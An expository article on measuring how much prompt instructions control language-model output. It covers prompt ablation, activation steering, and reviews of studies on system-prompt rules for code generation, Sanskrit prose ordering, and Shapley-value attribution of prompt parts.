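# How far prompts control what language models write: evidence from removing instructions in technical tasks

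## What prompt ablation measures, and what activation steering is

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use these models to answer questions and to write prose and software, and they usually ask for a particular kind of output with instructions such as "answer in French", "leave out the comments" or "run the tests before you finish". In prompt ablation, a tester measures how the output changes when one part of the prompt, the text that the model receives, is removed, added or replaced and everything else stays fixed. The term comes from medicine, where ablation means the removal of tissue.

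Activation steering aims at the same kind of influence without the words. The experimenter changes numbers inside the network while it generates text.

### From prompt to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Anthropic's Claude models, one token covers about 3.5 characters of English, according to the company's *Glossary*. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, examples and the task itself. The model uses the prompt to compute a score for every token it could write next, then turns the scores into probabilities. In a step called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text, and the process repeats.

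Suppose a model is writing a Python function and has reached the start of an indented line, where it could use spaces or a tab. Spaces have a score of 2, a tab has a score of 1, and we ignore all other tokens. The conversion raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the sum, which gives spaces 73% and the tab 27%. If the user adds "use tabs", the extra tokens in the prompt change the scores and make the tab more likely, without switching on a formatting rule elsewhere in the software.

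A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them, as Real Python, a tutorial site for programmers, explains. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises spaces to 88% and a temperature of 2 lowers them to 62%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, but the same prompt often still gives different text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this remaining variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches, the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers, and the rounding errors change with the order. On some recent models, testers cannot turn the randomness down. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any non-default temperature, and Claude Haiku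 5.5 can do so too. Testers therefore learn very little from comparing one output with an instruction to one without, and have to compare proportions across many outputs.

A user may type instructions into a request, and a developer who builds a product on a model puts standing instructions into a system prompt, which comes before every user request. Instructions from different people can conflict, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which ones apply. Prompts often also contain examples (sample inputs with the desired outputs), from which the model can pick up an unstated format.

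Coding agents can also get instructions from files. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in repeated steps, and many agents read an instruction file from the code repository in every session. One common format is AGENTS.md. According to its website, over 60,000 open-source projects use it, and the short sample there includes the style rule "single quotes, no semicolons" and the command that runs the tests. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, reads a file named CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the contents as "context, not enforced configuration" and advises people who must block an action to use a hook, which is ordinary software that runs regardless of what the model generates. It also recommends rules concrete enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". Concrete rules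 also let testers count how often a model follows them.

### Control, compliance and task success

The default is what a model produces when the prompt says nothing about the matter. Control is the change in some property of the output that an instruction causes, measured against that default:

control = share of outputs with the property when the instruction is present − share when it is absent

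Suppose a model indents with tabs in 10% of its outputs and with spaces in the other 90% when the prompt doesn't mention indentation. If adding "use tabs" raises tab use to 95%, the instruction has 85 percentage points of control. If adding "use spaces" raises space use to 99%, that instruction is followed more often but has only 9 points of control. A user who sees only outputs written with these instructions cannot tell which one changed the model's behavior more.

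Compliance means that the output does what the instruction says. Task success means that the output solves the task, which in coding usually means passing a set of tests. A common measure is Pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single generated answer passes all tests. For the instruction "use tabs", compliance and task success are independent, since a tab-indented program may return the wrong answer and one indented with spaces may pass every test. A script can check compliance by looking at the first character of each indented line, without running the program. For "write correct code", complying is the same as succeeding at the task, so the same tests measure both. The model was presumably already producing code as correct as it could, so this instruction may change little.

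Following an instruction sometimes affects whether the task succeeds. In a Makefile, a file that lists build commands, the command lines must by default start with a tab, so a model that ignores "use tabs" breaks the build. Whether following a rule helps depends on the rule and the task, so a tester has to measure it separately from whether the model follows the rule.

### Three designs

In a leave-one-out ablation, the tester removes one instruction from the prompt and compares the result with that of the full prompt. A prompt with ten instructions therefore needs eleven conditions. Each comparison measures what one instruction contributes when the other nine are present. These contributions tend to look small for ordinary prompts. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) removed segments from automatically optimised prompts on five datasets, and the average task score fell by 0.029 without the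 segment that assigns the model a role and by 0.035 without the one that prescribes the response format.

The tester can also start from a prompt with no rules and add one instruction at a time, which measures what a rule does by itself. The results can differ a good deal from those of leave-one-out, as LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026) show in *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* They took 61 theorems from 12 papers, hid each theorem, and divided the material leading up to it into six parts, such as definitions, mathematical objects and constraints. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then tried to conjecture the theorem from all six parts, from each set of five, and from each part alone, which gave 13 conditions and 793 conjectures. A second model scored each conjecture from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the hidden theorem.

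With all six parts, the average match was 0.607. Removing any one part lowered the average by at most 0.087, yet the best single part on its own reached only 0.457. The ranking also changed. Removing the constraints lowered the average most, but on their own they scored 0.348, well below the mathematical objects. LaHue and colleagues ablated information, not instructions, so the effect sizes can't be applied to coding rules. But the same logic applies to ablating instructions, and it is one reason why removing one part at a time can mislead.

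The simplest ablation compares the full prompt with an empty one. It needs only two conditions, but it measures the joint effect of all the instructions and can't show which of them mattered. *The Brittle Compass* (2026) tested prompts for classifying Slovak news coverage of migration. When both the task instruction and the examples were removed, GPT-4o mini's macro F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that weights all categories equally, dropped from 0.9729 to 0.2284. But the deleted text included the description of the task, and a model that hasn't been told the task will do badly however well it follows rules. To measure control over style or conduct, the tester has to keep the task in the prompt and remove only the rules around it.

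### How noise hides an effect

Suppose a tester generates 100 outputs with a rule in the prompt, and 80 comply. Without the rule, 75 of 100 comply. The gap is 5 points. Because of sampling, a second run would give somewhat different counts, and the standard error describes how much the gap would typically vary from run to run. For two independent proportions it is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.059,

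or about 6 points. By the usual convention a gap has to be about twice its standard error before anyone treats it as real, and this one is smaller than a single standard error. The 95% interval runs from roughly −7 to +17 points. The rule might do nothing, might be slightly harmful, or might lift compliance by a sixth. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a true 5-point effect at these rates, the tester would need about 1,100 outputs per condition.

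An ablation can detect smaller effects without adding more tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the test contains only some of the questions it could have. Running both conditions on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task removes much of the data noise, and averaging several outputs per task reduces the prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing the overall scores of two models that each solve about half the problems has a standard error of about 6 points, so a gap must reach 11 points to be significant. Using both methods lowers the standard error to 1–2 points and the required gap to 2–4. The gain may well be larger in an ablation, because two versions of a prompt on one model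 should produce more similar results than two different models.

Published error bars may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. One common mistake is to count ten outputs on each of ten tasks as 100 independent observations. The same paper uses a simple safeguard, a null test that compares two samples from the same model under identical conditions, so any difference between them is noise.

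Leave-one-out designs run many tests at once, which raises the chance of a false positive. With six tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one would be about one in four if the tests were independent. LaHue and colleagues corrected for this. The uncorrected interval for their largest loss excluded zero, but after correction the loss was just short of significance (p = .055).

A null result has three possible explanations. The instruction may be weak, so that the model mostly ignores it. The model may already comply by default. If 75% of outputs obey a rule that isn't in the prompt, adding the rule can raise compliance by at most 25 points, and if 99% do, even a perfectly obeyed rule will appear to have almost no effect. The test may also be too small. In an arithmetic puzzle in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), the prompt told the model to report a smaller number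 than it had calculated, and all five sampled answers were 1. With that instruction removed, all five were still 1, but zero changes in five samples is compatible with a true rate of change as high as 45%. When the experimenters removed a different part of the prompt, four answers were 60 and one was 30, which they interpreted as the model following the "smaller number" instruction after all.

The compliance rate without the rule shows whether the default leaves any room for improvement. It also helps to try the opposite instruction. If "use tabs" doesn't change a model's indentation but "use spaces" does, then prompts can influence its indentation, and "use tabs" probably had no effect because the model was already using tabs.

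### Activation steering

A language model consists of a stack of layers. For each token, the network carries a long list of numbers, a vector, up through the stack, and every layer adds the results of its own calculations to it. These vectors are the activations. In GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, each has 1,600 numbers. The model computes the scores for the next token from the vector that leaves the last layer. A prompt influences the activations only through its tokens. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes prompting as changing the starting point and steering as deflecting the path from there.

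The standard recipe, which Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, call difference-in-means, needs two contrasting sets of prompts. To steer towards tabs, an experimenter might collect a few hundred code files indented with tabs and the same files indented with spaces, run both sets through the model, and record the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the averages:

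v = mean(target prompts) − mean(contrast prompts)

The files differ only in indentation, so whatever else they have in common should largely cancel out. During generation the experimenter adds the vector to the activation h at the chosen layer:

h' = h + αv

Here α is the steering strength. As an example, suppose each activation has two numbers instead of thousands. If the target average is (3, 1) and the contrast average is (1, 2), then v = (2, −1), and a strength of 0.5 changes an activation of (0, 4) to (1, 3.5). The later layers then use the changed values. Steering adds the same shift to every activation, whatever the input. Control is defined as before, except that the baseline is α = 0 instead of a prompt without the instruction. A program written by a steered model can comply and still fail its tests, as it can with prompting.

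Activation steering took its present form in 2023. Dathathri and colleagues had used a separate classifier in 2020 to push activations towards a desired attribute, and Subramani and colleagues had found steering vectors in 2022 by running an optimisation for each one. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed vectors without optimisation by subtracting the activations of one prompt from those of another, such as "Love" minus "Hate". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's outputs containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. Later methods average over many prompts, so the vector depends less on the wording of a single pair. Turner and colleagues hoped that steering would be more reliable than prompting, and later benchmarks tested this.

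Steering requires more access to the model than prompting, which only involves writing an instruction. To steer, the experimenter has to read and change activations during generation. In practice, this means either running a model whose weights are available or working at the company that owns the model, because ordinary commercial interfaces only accept and return text.

Steering also requires choosing a layer and a strength. Turner and colleagues tuned both by trial. They describe the middle layers as the most effective in general, yet their wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48. Abdullaev and colleagues note that researchers usually pick the layer using held-out data, examples set aside for the purpose. If the strength is too low, nothing visible changes, but raising it can damage unrelated abilities. Ostermann and colleagues explain that such side effects can occur because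 models often store several concepts in overlapping directions, so a push along one can also move others.

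## Adding rules to a system prompt for writing functions

In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) measured how adding rules to a system prompt affects the single functions a model writes. They started from a short system prompt, added one rule at a time and ran the resulting code against tests. When the prompt contained the task but no examples, the rules made little difference. When it also contained examples, the rules raised the pass rate a lot in Java, mainly because the examples had first lowered it.

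### Five prompts and 360 configurations

The baseline prompt is 21 tokens long. It calls the model "a highly skilled code generator" and asks for an executable method (a function that belongs to a class) that fits a description. Each longer prompt keeps the text of the previous one and adds a rule:

- The signature rule requires the model to keep to the parameters and output type given in the description (48 tokens).
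- The error rule requires the method to handle invalid inputs and runtime problems (69 tokens).
- The thinking rule asks the model to think step by step before it writes code and to keep the reasoning private (100 tokens).
- The edge-case rule asks for enough edge cases "to pass all potential unit tests" (117 tokens).

The tasks come from CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Java and 230 Python functions taken from open-source projects, each with its own tests. Cheng and Mastropaolo used four open models. One is GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The other three are different sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family trained mainly on code.

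They also varied the examples in the prompts. Some prompts had none, some had the same three for every task, and some had the three most similar to the task at hand, which a search program retrieved from 100,000 solved tasks per language. Four models, five prompts, two languages and three choices of examples make 120 set-ups. They ran each set-up in three ways, for a total of 360 configurations: one answer at temperature 0, one answer at temperature 1, and five answers at temperature 1. They scored the five-answer runs with Pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of the five answers passes.

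### Rules that repair the damage from examples

These are the Pass@1 figures for GPT-OSS-20B at temperature 0, in percent. Each column adds one rule to the column on its left.

| Language and examples | Baseline | + signature | + errors | + thinking | + edge cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, none | 39.57 | 42.17 | 37.83 | 40.43 | 40.00 |
| Java, fixed | 14.35 | 20.43 | 25.22 | 26.09 | 29.57 |
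| Java, retrieved | 26.09 | 36.96 | 39.13 | 40.87 | 39.57 |
| Python, none | 20.87 | 24.35 | 20.43 | 22.61 | 16.96 |
| Python, fixed | 22.17 | 19.13 | 19.57 | 20.87 | 22.17 |
| Python, retrieved | 20.87 | 20.87 | 20.43 | 22.17 | 20.00 |

Without examples, none of the longer prompts produced results significantly different from the baseline in either language. In Java, the model solved between 87 and 97 of the 230 tasks with each prompt.

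In Java, the model solves 91 tasks with the baseline prompt and no examples, but only 33 when fixed examples are added. With those examples in the prompt, each added rule seems to help, and the full set of four roughly doubles the number solved, to 68. That is still 23 fewer than with no examples and no rules. Retrieved examples do less harm. With them, the model solves 60 tasks using the baseline prompt and 94 using the best prompt, three more than the baseline without examples.

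The effect of the rules depends on whether the prompt also contains examples, which statisticians call an interaction. With all four rules added, the model solves one more Java task when the prompt has no examples and 35 more when it has fixed ones. A developer who tested the rules only in a prompt with examples would conclude that rules matter a great deal. But deleting the examples would have worked better than adding all four rules to the fixed examples, and about as well as adding them to the retrieved ones.

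With retrieved examples, the signature rule accounts for 25 of the 34 tasks regained. Perhaps the model had been copying names or types from the examples, and the rule made it use the requested ones. Cheng and Mastropaolo didn't sort the failures by cause across the benchmark, so this is a guess. They also always added the rules in the same order, so the figures don't show what the error rule would do without the signature rule before it.

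In Python, adding examples did not reduce the number of tasks solved. The baseline solves 48 tasks without examples, 51 with fixed ones and 48 with retrieved ones, so the rules had no loss to reverse, and they had no significant effect. Cheng and Mastropaolo attribute the difference between the languages to Java's verbose syntax and explicit types, which give an instruction more to act on. That may be part of the explanation, but the retrieved Java examples came from a different dataset than the Python ones, and a poor match between the Java examples and the Java tasks could produce the same pattern.

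At temperature 1, GPT-OSS-20B solved 103 Java tasks with retrieved examples and all four rules, against 98 with the same rules and no examples. When it had five attempts per task, it solved 124 with the examples and 112 without them. Nobody tested these gaps for significance, but they suggest that relevant examples and detailed rules together can help a user who can choose among several answers.

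### McNemar's test

Each comparison uses the same 230 tasks for both prompts, so their results can be compared task by task. McNemar's test does this for pass-or-fail results. The counts below are calculated from the published pass rates and odds ratio for GPT-OSS-20B in Java with fixed examples at temperature 0.

| | Passes with all four rules | Fails with all four rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes with baseline** | 25 | 8 |
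| **Fails with baseline** | 43 | 154 |

The test leaves out the 25 tasks that pass under both prompts and the 154 that fail under both, since they don't favour either prompt. The results of the other 51 tasks changed, 43 in one direction and 8 in the other. If the rules made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries. Cheng and Mastropaolo also applied Holm's correction, which accounts for running many tests.

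The odds ratio for matched pairs is one count of changed tasks divided by the other:

43 / 8 = 5.38

The rules fixed about five tasks for every one they broke, but the share of tasks solved only doubled, from 14.35 to 29.57%. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with retrieved Java examples and five attempts, the thinking rule raised the pass rate by half, from 31.30 to 46.96%. Cheng and Mastropaolo describe code written with the rule in this setup as 19 times more likely to be correct, but that figure is an odds ratio (19.01, the second largest in the study). It is so high because about 38 tasks changed for the better and only 2 for the worse.

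A non-significant result doesn't rule out a small effect. If the outcome changes on 30 of the 230 tasks, those tasks have to split at least 21 to 9 for the p-value to fall below 0.05. That is a gap of 12 tasks, or about 5 points, and Holm's correction can require a larger one. A rule that reliably added two points would probably not reach significance.

Across all models and settings the study compares a longer prompt with the baseline 288 times. Counting the significant results shows how much depends on the examples:

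| Language and examples | Comparisons | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, none | 48 | 2 | 5 |
| Java, fixed or retrieved | 96 | 59 | 0 |
| Python, none | 48 | 0 | 1 |
| Python, fixed or retrieved | 96 | 1 | 0 |

The abstract describes Java as much more sensitive to system prompts than Python, which is true when the prompt includes examples. Without examples, rules seldom had a clear effect in either language, and the clear effects were usually harmful.

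### Larger models lose more to examples

All six of the harmful cases come from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters. Here are the Java figures for the three Qwen sizes at temperature 0, with the baseline first and all four rules second:

| Model | No examples | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 32.61 → 26.52 | 29.57 → 33.04 | 26.09 → 31.30 |
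| Qwen 7B | 32.61 → 35.22 | 13.04 → 28.70 | 12.17 → 21.30 |
| Qwen 32B | 37.39 → 39.57 | 6.96 → 27.83 | 17.83 → 34.35 |

Without examples, the smallest model's pass rate rises slightly to 35.65% with the signature rule, then drops to 27.39% with the error rule as well. Adding the thinking and edge-case rules barely changes it. Compared with the baseline, the full set of rules fixes 6 tasks and breaks 20. The model may be following the error rule and raising exceptions where the tests expect an ordinary return value, or it may follow the task description less well as the prompt gets longer. Pass rates can't show which explanation is right.

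The 32-billion-parameter model gains a little from rules when there are no examples. Its best result, 42.61% with the thinking rule, is the only significant improvement at temperature 0 without examples. Adding fixed examples to the baseline prompt reduces the number of tasks it solves from 86 to 16, while the smallest model drops from 75 to 68. Larger models may be better at picking up patterns from their prompts, including unhelpful ones, but three sizes from one family are weak evidence for a general rule. No combination of rules and examples brought the 32B model above its baseline without examples.

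The thinking rule also shows how much the effect of an added rule depends on the rest of the prompt. With fixed examples, the 32B model solves 68 Java tasks when the prompt ends with the error rule, but only 52 when the thinking rule is added. Without examples, the same addition raises the number solved from 96 to 98.

### Passing the tests and following the rules

Cheng and Mastropaolo chose one Java task to examine closely because its results varied so much. The task is to write a method that reads data from an input stream into a buffer. Without examples, Qwen 32B passed the tests with only one of the five prompts, the one that ends with the thinking rule.

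Its answer there was identical to the one it gave with the error rule, except that the failing version also set a field called `position` to zero. The project's own code tracks its place with fields called `pointer` and `size`. One line changed the task from fail to pass, so careful thinking is unlikely to explain the difference. With the edge-case rule, the model wrote a loop that reads until the stream ends. This is sounder than the single read in the passing version, which works only if the stream reports its full length in advance. The loop version still failed, probably because it also set a field that the project's code doesn't have, so the model arguably followed the edge-case rule and got a worse score.

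The study measures only whether code passes its tests, so it doesn't show whether the models followed each rule. A script could easily check this for some of the rules, by comparing signatures or by counting how many methods test for invalid input with and without the error rule. Without such checks, the flat Java row has at least two possible explanations: the models ignored the rules, or they followed them and doing so didn't help the code pass the tests.

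The other two rules are harder to check. The edge-case rule in effect tells the model to write correct code, which only the tests can check. The thinking rule asks for reasoning that the user won't see, but the Qwen2.5-Coder models have no separate place to write it. If they obey the rule fully, they write no reasoning text, and that text seems to be what helps. On multiple-choice questions, *ReasonLab* (2026) found that five ways of asking a model to reason each raised accuracy by about four points, however elaborate the request was. Repeating the prompt, which made it longer without asking for reasoning, did not raise accuracy. The gain from asking for reasoning disappeared on models that reason before every answer. Most leading models now do, so a "think first" rule probably helps them even less than it helped the models in this study.

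### Examples that help

Fixed examples did a lot of harm here, but an earlier experiment on the Python half of the same benchmark found that examples helped. In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) built CodePromptEval from 221 tasks. They wrote five optional additions to the prompt: two examples, an instruction to think step by step, a persona (a software developer who follows best practices), the function's signature and a list of available packages. Each task appears with all 32 combinations, for a total of 7,072 prompts. Because every addition occurs with and without every other one, this design can measure interactions between them that adding rules in a fixed sequence can't.

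GPT-4o's Pass@1 was lowest, at 47.1%, when the prompt added only the instruction to think, and highest, at 57.5%, when it added the signature and the examples. The model scored lower with all five additions than with those two. The persona, the package list and the thinking instruction had no significant effect on correctness for any of the three main models.

The two experiments use different kinds of examples. Those in CodePromptEval are sample inputs and outputs for the function the model has to write, such as the exact string that a time-formatting function should return for a given number, so they add facts about the task. The retrieved examples in the 2026 study are solutions to other tasks, which a model can imitate in the wrong ways. With signatures, too, giving the model information it lacked helped more than reminding it to use information it had. Khojah and colleagues added the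 signature itself, which gave the clearest gain of anything they tried. Cheng and Mastropaolo added an instruction to follow whatever signature the description contained, and without examples, GPT-OSS-20B solved six more Java tasks with that instruction, a non-significant gain.

Solved examples can mislead much bigger models too. In one case from *FindStatBench* (2026), Qwen3-235B was asked to program a classical operation on integer partitions. It wrote the standard ten-line program when it had no examples, but with five examples it wrote a different algorithm, which failed on all five. *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails* (2025) found that correctness in translating code between programming languages peaked at 5 to 25 examples and often fell when the prompt contained many more.

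A partial repeat of CodePromptEval gives a sense of how far to trust differences of a few points. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, reran some of the original prompts on GPT-4o at the same temperature. On the 195 tasks that both studies cover, the two examples raised Pass@1 from 47.7 to 51.6% in the original study and from 42.3 to 43.6% in the repeat. The instruction to think step by step lowered it slightly in both. Results were about 6.5 points lower overall in the repeat, so they differed more between laboratories than between prompts. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that prompting techniques "age" differently in different model families, but many of the differences they found amount to a handful of tasks, and they report no significance tests.

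### Baselines without a compliment

The baseline prompt in Cheng and Mastropaolo's study already contains an instruction and some praise. The study didn't test an empty system prompt, so its results don't show what the "highly skilled code generator" line does. The models are also small by late-2026 standards, and none of them could run tests and correct their own work, as the agents that repository instruction files are written for can.

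Two newer experiments fill part of the gap. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared a single neutral line, such as "Generate a solution for the following coding problem," with eight versions that put a persuasive passage before the request. These passages included flattery, an appeal to friendship and threats of "very negative consequences", but added almost nothing about what the code should do. Across five open models and about 180,000 answers, the threatening versions were associated with less correct and less secure code. Extra words in a prompt may therefore do harm even when they add no requirements.

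Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, tested personas on Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, which are much closer to the current frontier, and included a condition with no persona. They collected 480 answers across 12 coding tasks. On Claude Opus, a minimalist-engineer persona shortened the visible output by 30%, and a thorough-engineer persona lengthened it. Neither made the code more correct in these tests, though 12 tasks are too few to rule out a small gain.

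A third persona, a research librarian, did change correctness. In an unplanned analysis, Salomon and colleagues found that Claude Opus's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.67, and that it added an in-character disclaimer to 55 of its 60 answers and left out the code entirely in 12. GPT-5.5 did neither in any of its 59 complete answers.

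## Removing one rule at a time

Cheng and Mastropaolo built prompts up by adding rules in a fixed order. A developer tidying a long prompt instead deletes rules one at a time to see which ones matter. This can be badly misleading when rules overlap. In a study of Sanskrit, deleting any one of five rules slightly raised the score, but deleting all five cut it by about half.

### Five rules for Sanskrit prose

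Sanskrit poets arrange words freely to fit the metre, and neighbouring words often merge in writing. To make the grammar easier to follow, readers rewrite a verse as prose, with the words separated and in a standard order. Das, Jagadeeshan and colleagues (2025), in *Still Not There*, tested how well language models do this. For the ablation they used Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and verses from the *Mahābhārata*. The prompt contained five rules:

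- The splitting rule separates merged words.
- The clause rule puts clauses in the order of events and the main verb at the end of the sentence.
- The grouping rule puts adjectives and other modifiers directly before the words they describe.
- The order rule arranges the words within each clause, from the person addressed to the verb at the end.
- The particle rule puts small words such as "also" directly after the word they modify.

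The scores are in BLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference text that runs from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | BLEU | Change from all five rules |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 9.955 | −9.629 |
| All five rules | 19.584 | |
| Without the splitting rule | 20.005 | +0.421 |
| Without the clause rule | 20.862 | +1.278 |
| Without the grouping rule | 19.633 | +0.049 |
| Without the order rule | 20.116 | +0.532 |
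| Without the particle rule | 19.811 | +0.227 |

Removing any one rule raised the score, so all five leave-one-out contributions are negative. They add up to −2.507. If the effects of the rules were additive, the prompt without rules would score 19.584 + 2.507 = 22.091, but it scored 9.955.

The differences are too small to support Das and colleagues' suggestion that too many rules can be "marginally counterproductive". Elsewhere in the paper, the same model scores 8.983 on the same dataset with what appears to be the same bare prompt, almost a point lower than in the ablation. Four of the five changes are smaller than that unexplained gap. It is safer to conclude that deleting any one rule made little difference.

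The gain of 9.6 points from all the rules together is uncertain too, because the paper prints neither the bare prompt nor the full one. Two related prompts that it does print contain the five rules along with examples and a required answer format, so the full prompt may have differed from the bare one in more than the rules. A separate comparison kept three examples in the prompt and added only the rules. Phi-4's score rose from 10.587 to 11.065, and GPT-4o's from 23.821 to 24.789. The examples can't have already given Phi-4 the same benefit as the rules, because it scored only 10.587 with examples alone. Perhaps the examples kept the rules from helping more, or the full prompt in the ablation contained something else that raised the score.

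### What BLEU measures

BLEU counts the runs of one, two, three and four words that an output shares with the reference. For each length, p is the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference:

BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The factor b lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference and is 1 otherwise. One output in the study contained all 11 words of the reference in order, followed by one extra word. So 11 of its 12 words matched, as did 10 of 11 pairs, 9 of 10 runs of three and 8 of 9 runs of four. These matches give a score of 90.36.

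BLEU penalises any departure from the reference, even a different word order that a reader would accept. One of the paper's coauthors, an expert in Sanskrit poetry, rated 50 outputs of a smaller model that the team had trained for this task. The outputs from the *Mahābhārata* averaged 45.82 in BLEU and 7.74 out of 10 from the expert, while those from another epic, the *Rāmāyaṇa*, averaged 32.34 and 7.78. BLEU is more reliable for comparing two prompts on the same verses than for comparing two epics, but a change of half a point is still very weak evidence of a difference in quality.

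The expert's rating measures compliance, since it adds up points for each of the five rules that an output follows. Das and colleagues didn't apply it to the ablation, so it is unknown whether Phi-4 stopped following a rule when it was removed from the prompt. GPT-4o, at least, followed the rules unevenly. When a prompt asked it to apply the rules step by step, it wrote "Applying Rule 4" but left two phrases in the opposite order to the one rule 4 prescribes.

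### Rules that stand in for one another

The clause rule and the order rule both require the verb at the end, so deleting one leaves that instruction in the prompt. The rules may also overlap less directly, since any one of them might be enough to show the model that it should rearrange the Sanskrit words and not, for example, explain the verse.

A made-up example with two rules, A and B, shows how this affects an ablation. In the first column of scores, A is "put the verb last" and B is "end each sentence with its verb", so either rule is enough on its own. In the second column of scores, A is "save the results in `output.csv`" and B is "separate the columns with semicolons", and the score rises only if the model does both.

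| Rules in the prompt | Either rule is enough | Both rules are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Only A | 20 | 10 |
| Only B | 20 | 10 |
| Both | 20 | 20 |
| Sum of the two leave-one-out contributions | 0 | 20 |

In both cases, the two rules together add 10 points. When either rule is enough on its own, each has a leave-one-out value of zero, and a developer who therefore deletes both loses all 10 points. When both rules are necessary, removing either one loses the whole gain, so each is credited with 10 points and the contributions add up to twice the real gain.

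The Slovak news study, *The Brittle Compass*, has a real example of the first kind, though in classification rather than generation. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.973 with both a task description and examples in the prompt. It reached 0.960 without the description and 0.977 without the examples, but only 0.326 without either. The two leave-one-out contributions add up to 0.009, while removing both parts lowers the score by 0.647. Either part can specify which labels to use, which is most of the information the model needs for a classification task.

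### Averaging over every order

Testing every combination of rules shows which of them overlap. With five rules there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, of which Das and colleagues tested seven. A full set of results is hard to read, however, and the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, reduces it to one number per rule. The tester starts from the bare prompt, adds the rules one by one and notes how much the score changes when each one joins. A rule's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

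φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ (score with rule i and the rules before it − score with only the rules before it)

Here n is the number of rules, and the sum runs over all n! orders. In the case where either rule is enough, the rule that comes first adds 10 points and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 5. Shapley values always add up to the total gain, but leave-one-out contributions may not.

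In the Slovak study, adding the description to GPT-4.1's prompt raises the score by 0.651 without the examples and by 0.013 with them, an average of 0.332. Adding the examples changes the score by 0.633 without the description and by −0.004 with it, an average of 0.315. The two therefore contribute almost equally for this model, although *The Brittle Compass* concludes that instructions are critical and examples optional. That conclusion fits GPT-4o mini better, where the description adds an average of 0.490 and the examples 0.254. Each score comes from a single run.

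The Sanskrit study doesn't have enough results to calculate Shapley values for the five rules. But whatever the 25 missing scores are, the values must add up to 9.629, an average of 1.93 per rule. If the prompts differed only in the rules, at least one rule has a positive Shapley value, even though leave-one-out gives every rule a negative contribution.

The number of possible combinations doubles with each added rule. Twenty rules give about a million combinations, while removing one rule at a time takes only 21 prompts. Each prompt also has to run on many tasks, and a coding agent may take several minutes on each task.

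Testers can instead try a random sample of the orders. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) asked models to choose between two flights and divided the question into 49 pieces, mostly single words. Trying 1,000 random orders took up to 50,000 prompts. Using larger pieces takes fewer prompts but changes the result. For one model, the prices and travel times received 19% of the credit when every word counted separately, and 41% when Mohammadi grouped the words into ten phrases.

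Fitting a regression is another option. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, gave two models the sum "3+2=" with every combination of ten worked examples and a choice of seven short texts, mostly instructions, for a total of 8,192 prompts. A regression that gave each part one fixed effect produced nearly the same ranking as the Shapley values, with correlations of 0.969 and 0.997. A regression can also work from a sample of the combinations, without running them all. But the fixed effects explained only about three quarters of the variation in the score. Lauziere and colleagues read the score, a probability, directly from the model without sampling answers, so the rest of the variation must come mostly from how the parts combine.

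Oddly, on GPT-OSS-20B, "Pretend you're a math expert" lowered the probability that the answer began with "5" about as much as "Ignore what I say next" did. The score covered only the first token, so the model may just have become more likely to begin with a sentence. The effects of harmful parts could also overlap, with two wrong examples together often doing less damage than expected from their separate effects.

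### When the average hides too much

In the made-up table, each rule has a Shapley value of 5 in both cases, so a developer can't tell from it whether one rule is enough or both are necessary. Opposite effects can also cancel out in a Shapley value. Mohammadi made ten small changes to the wording and layout of the flight question and tested all 1,024 combinations. Putting both flights on one line raised one model's log-odds of choosing the first flight by 0.38 when it was the only change, and lowered them by 0.38 when the other nine were already in place. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so zero means both answers are equally likely.) The Shapley value for this change was −0.08, which suggests that it hardly matters.

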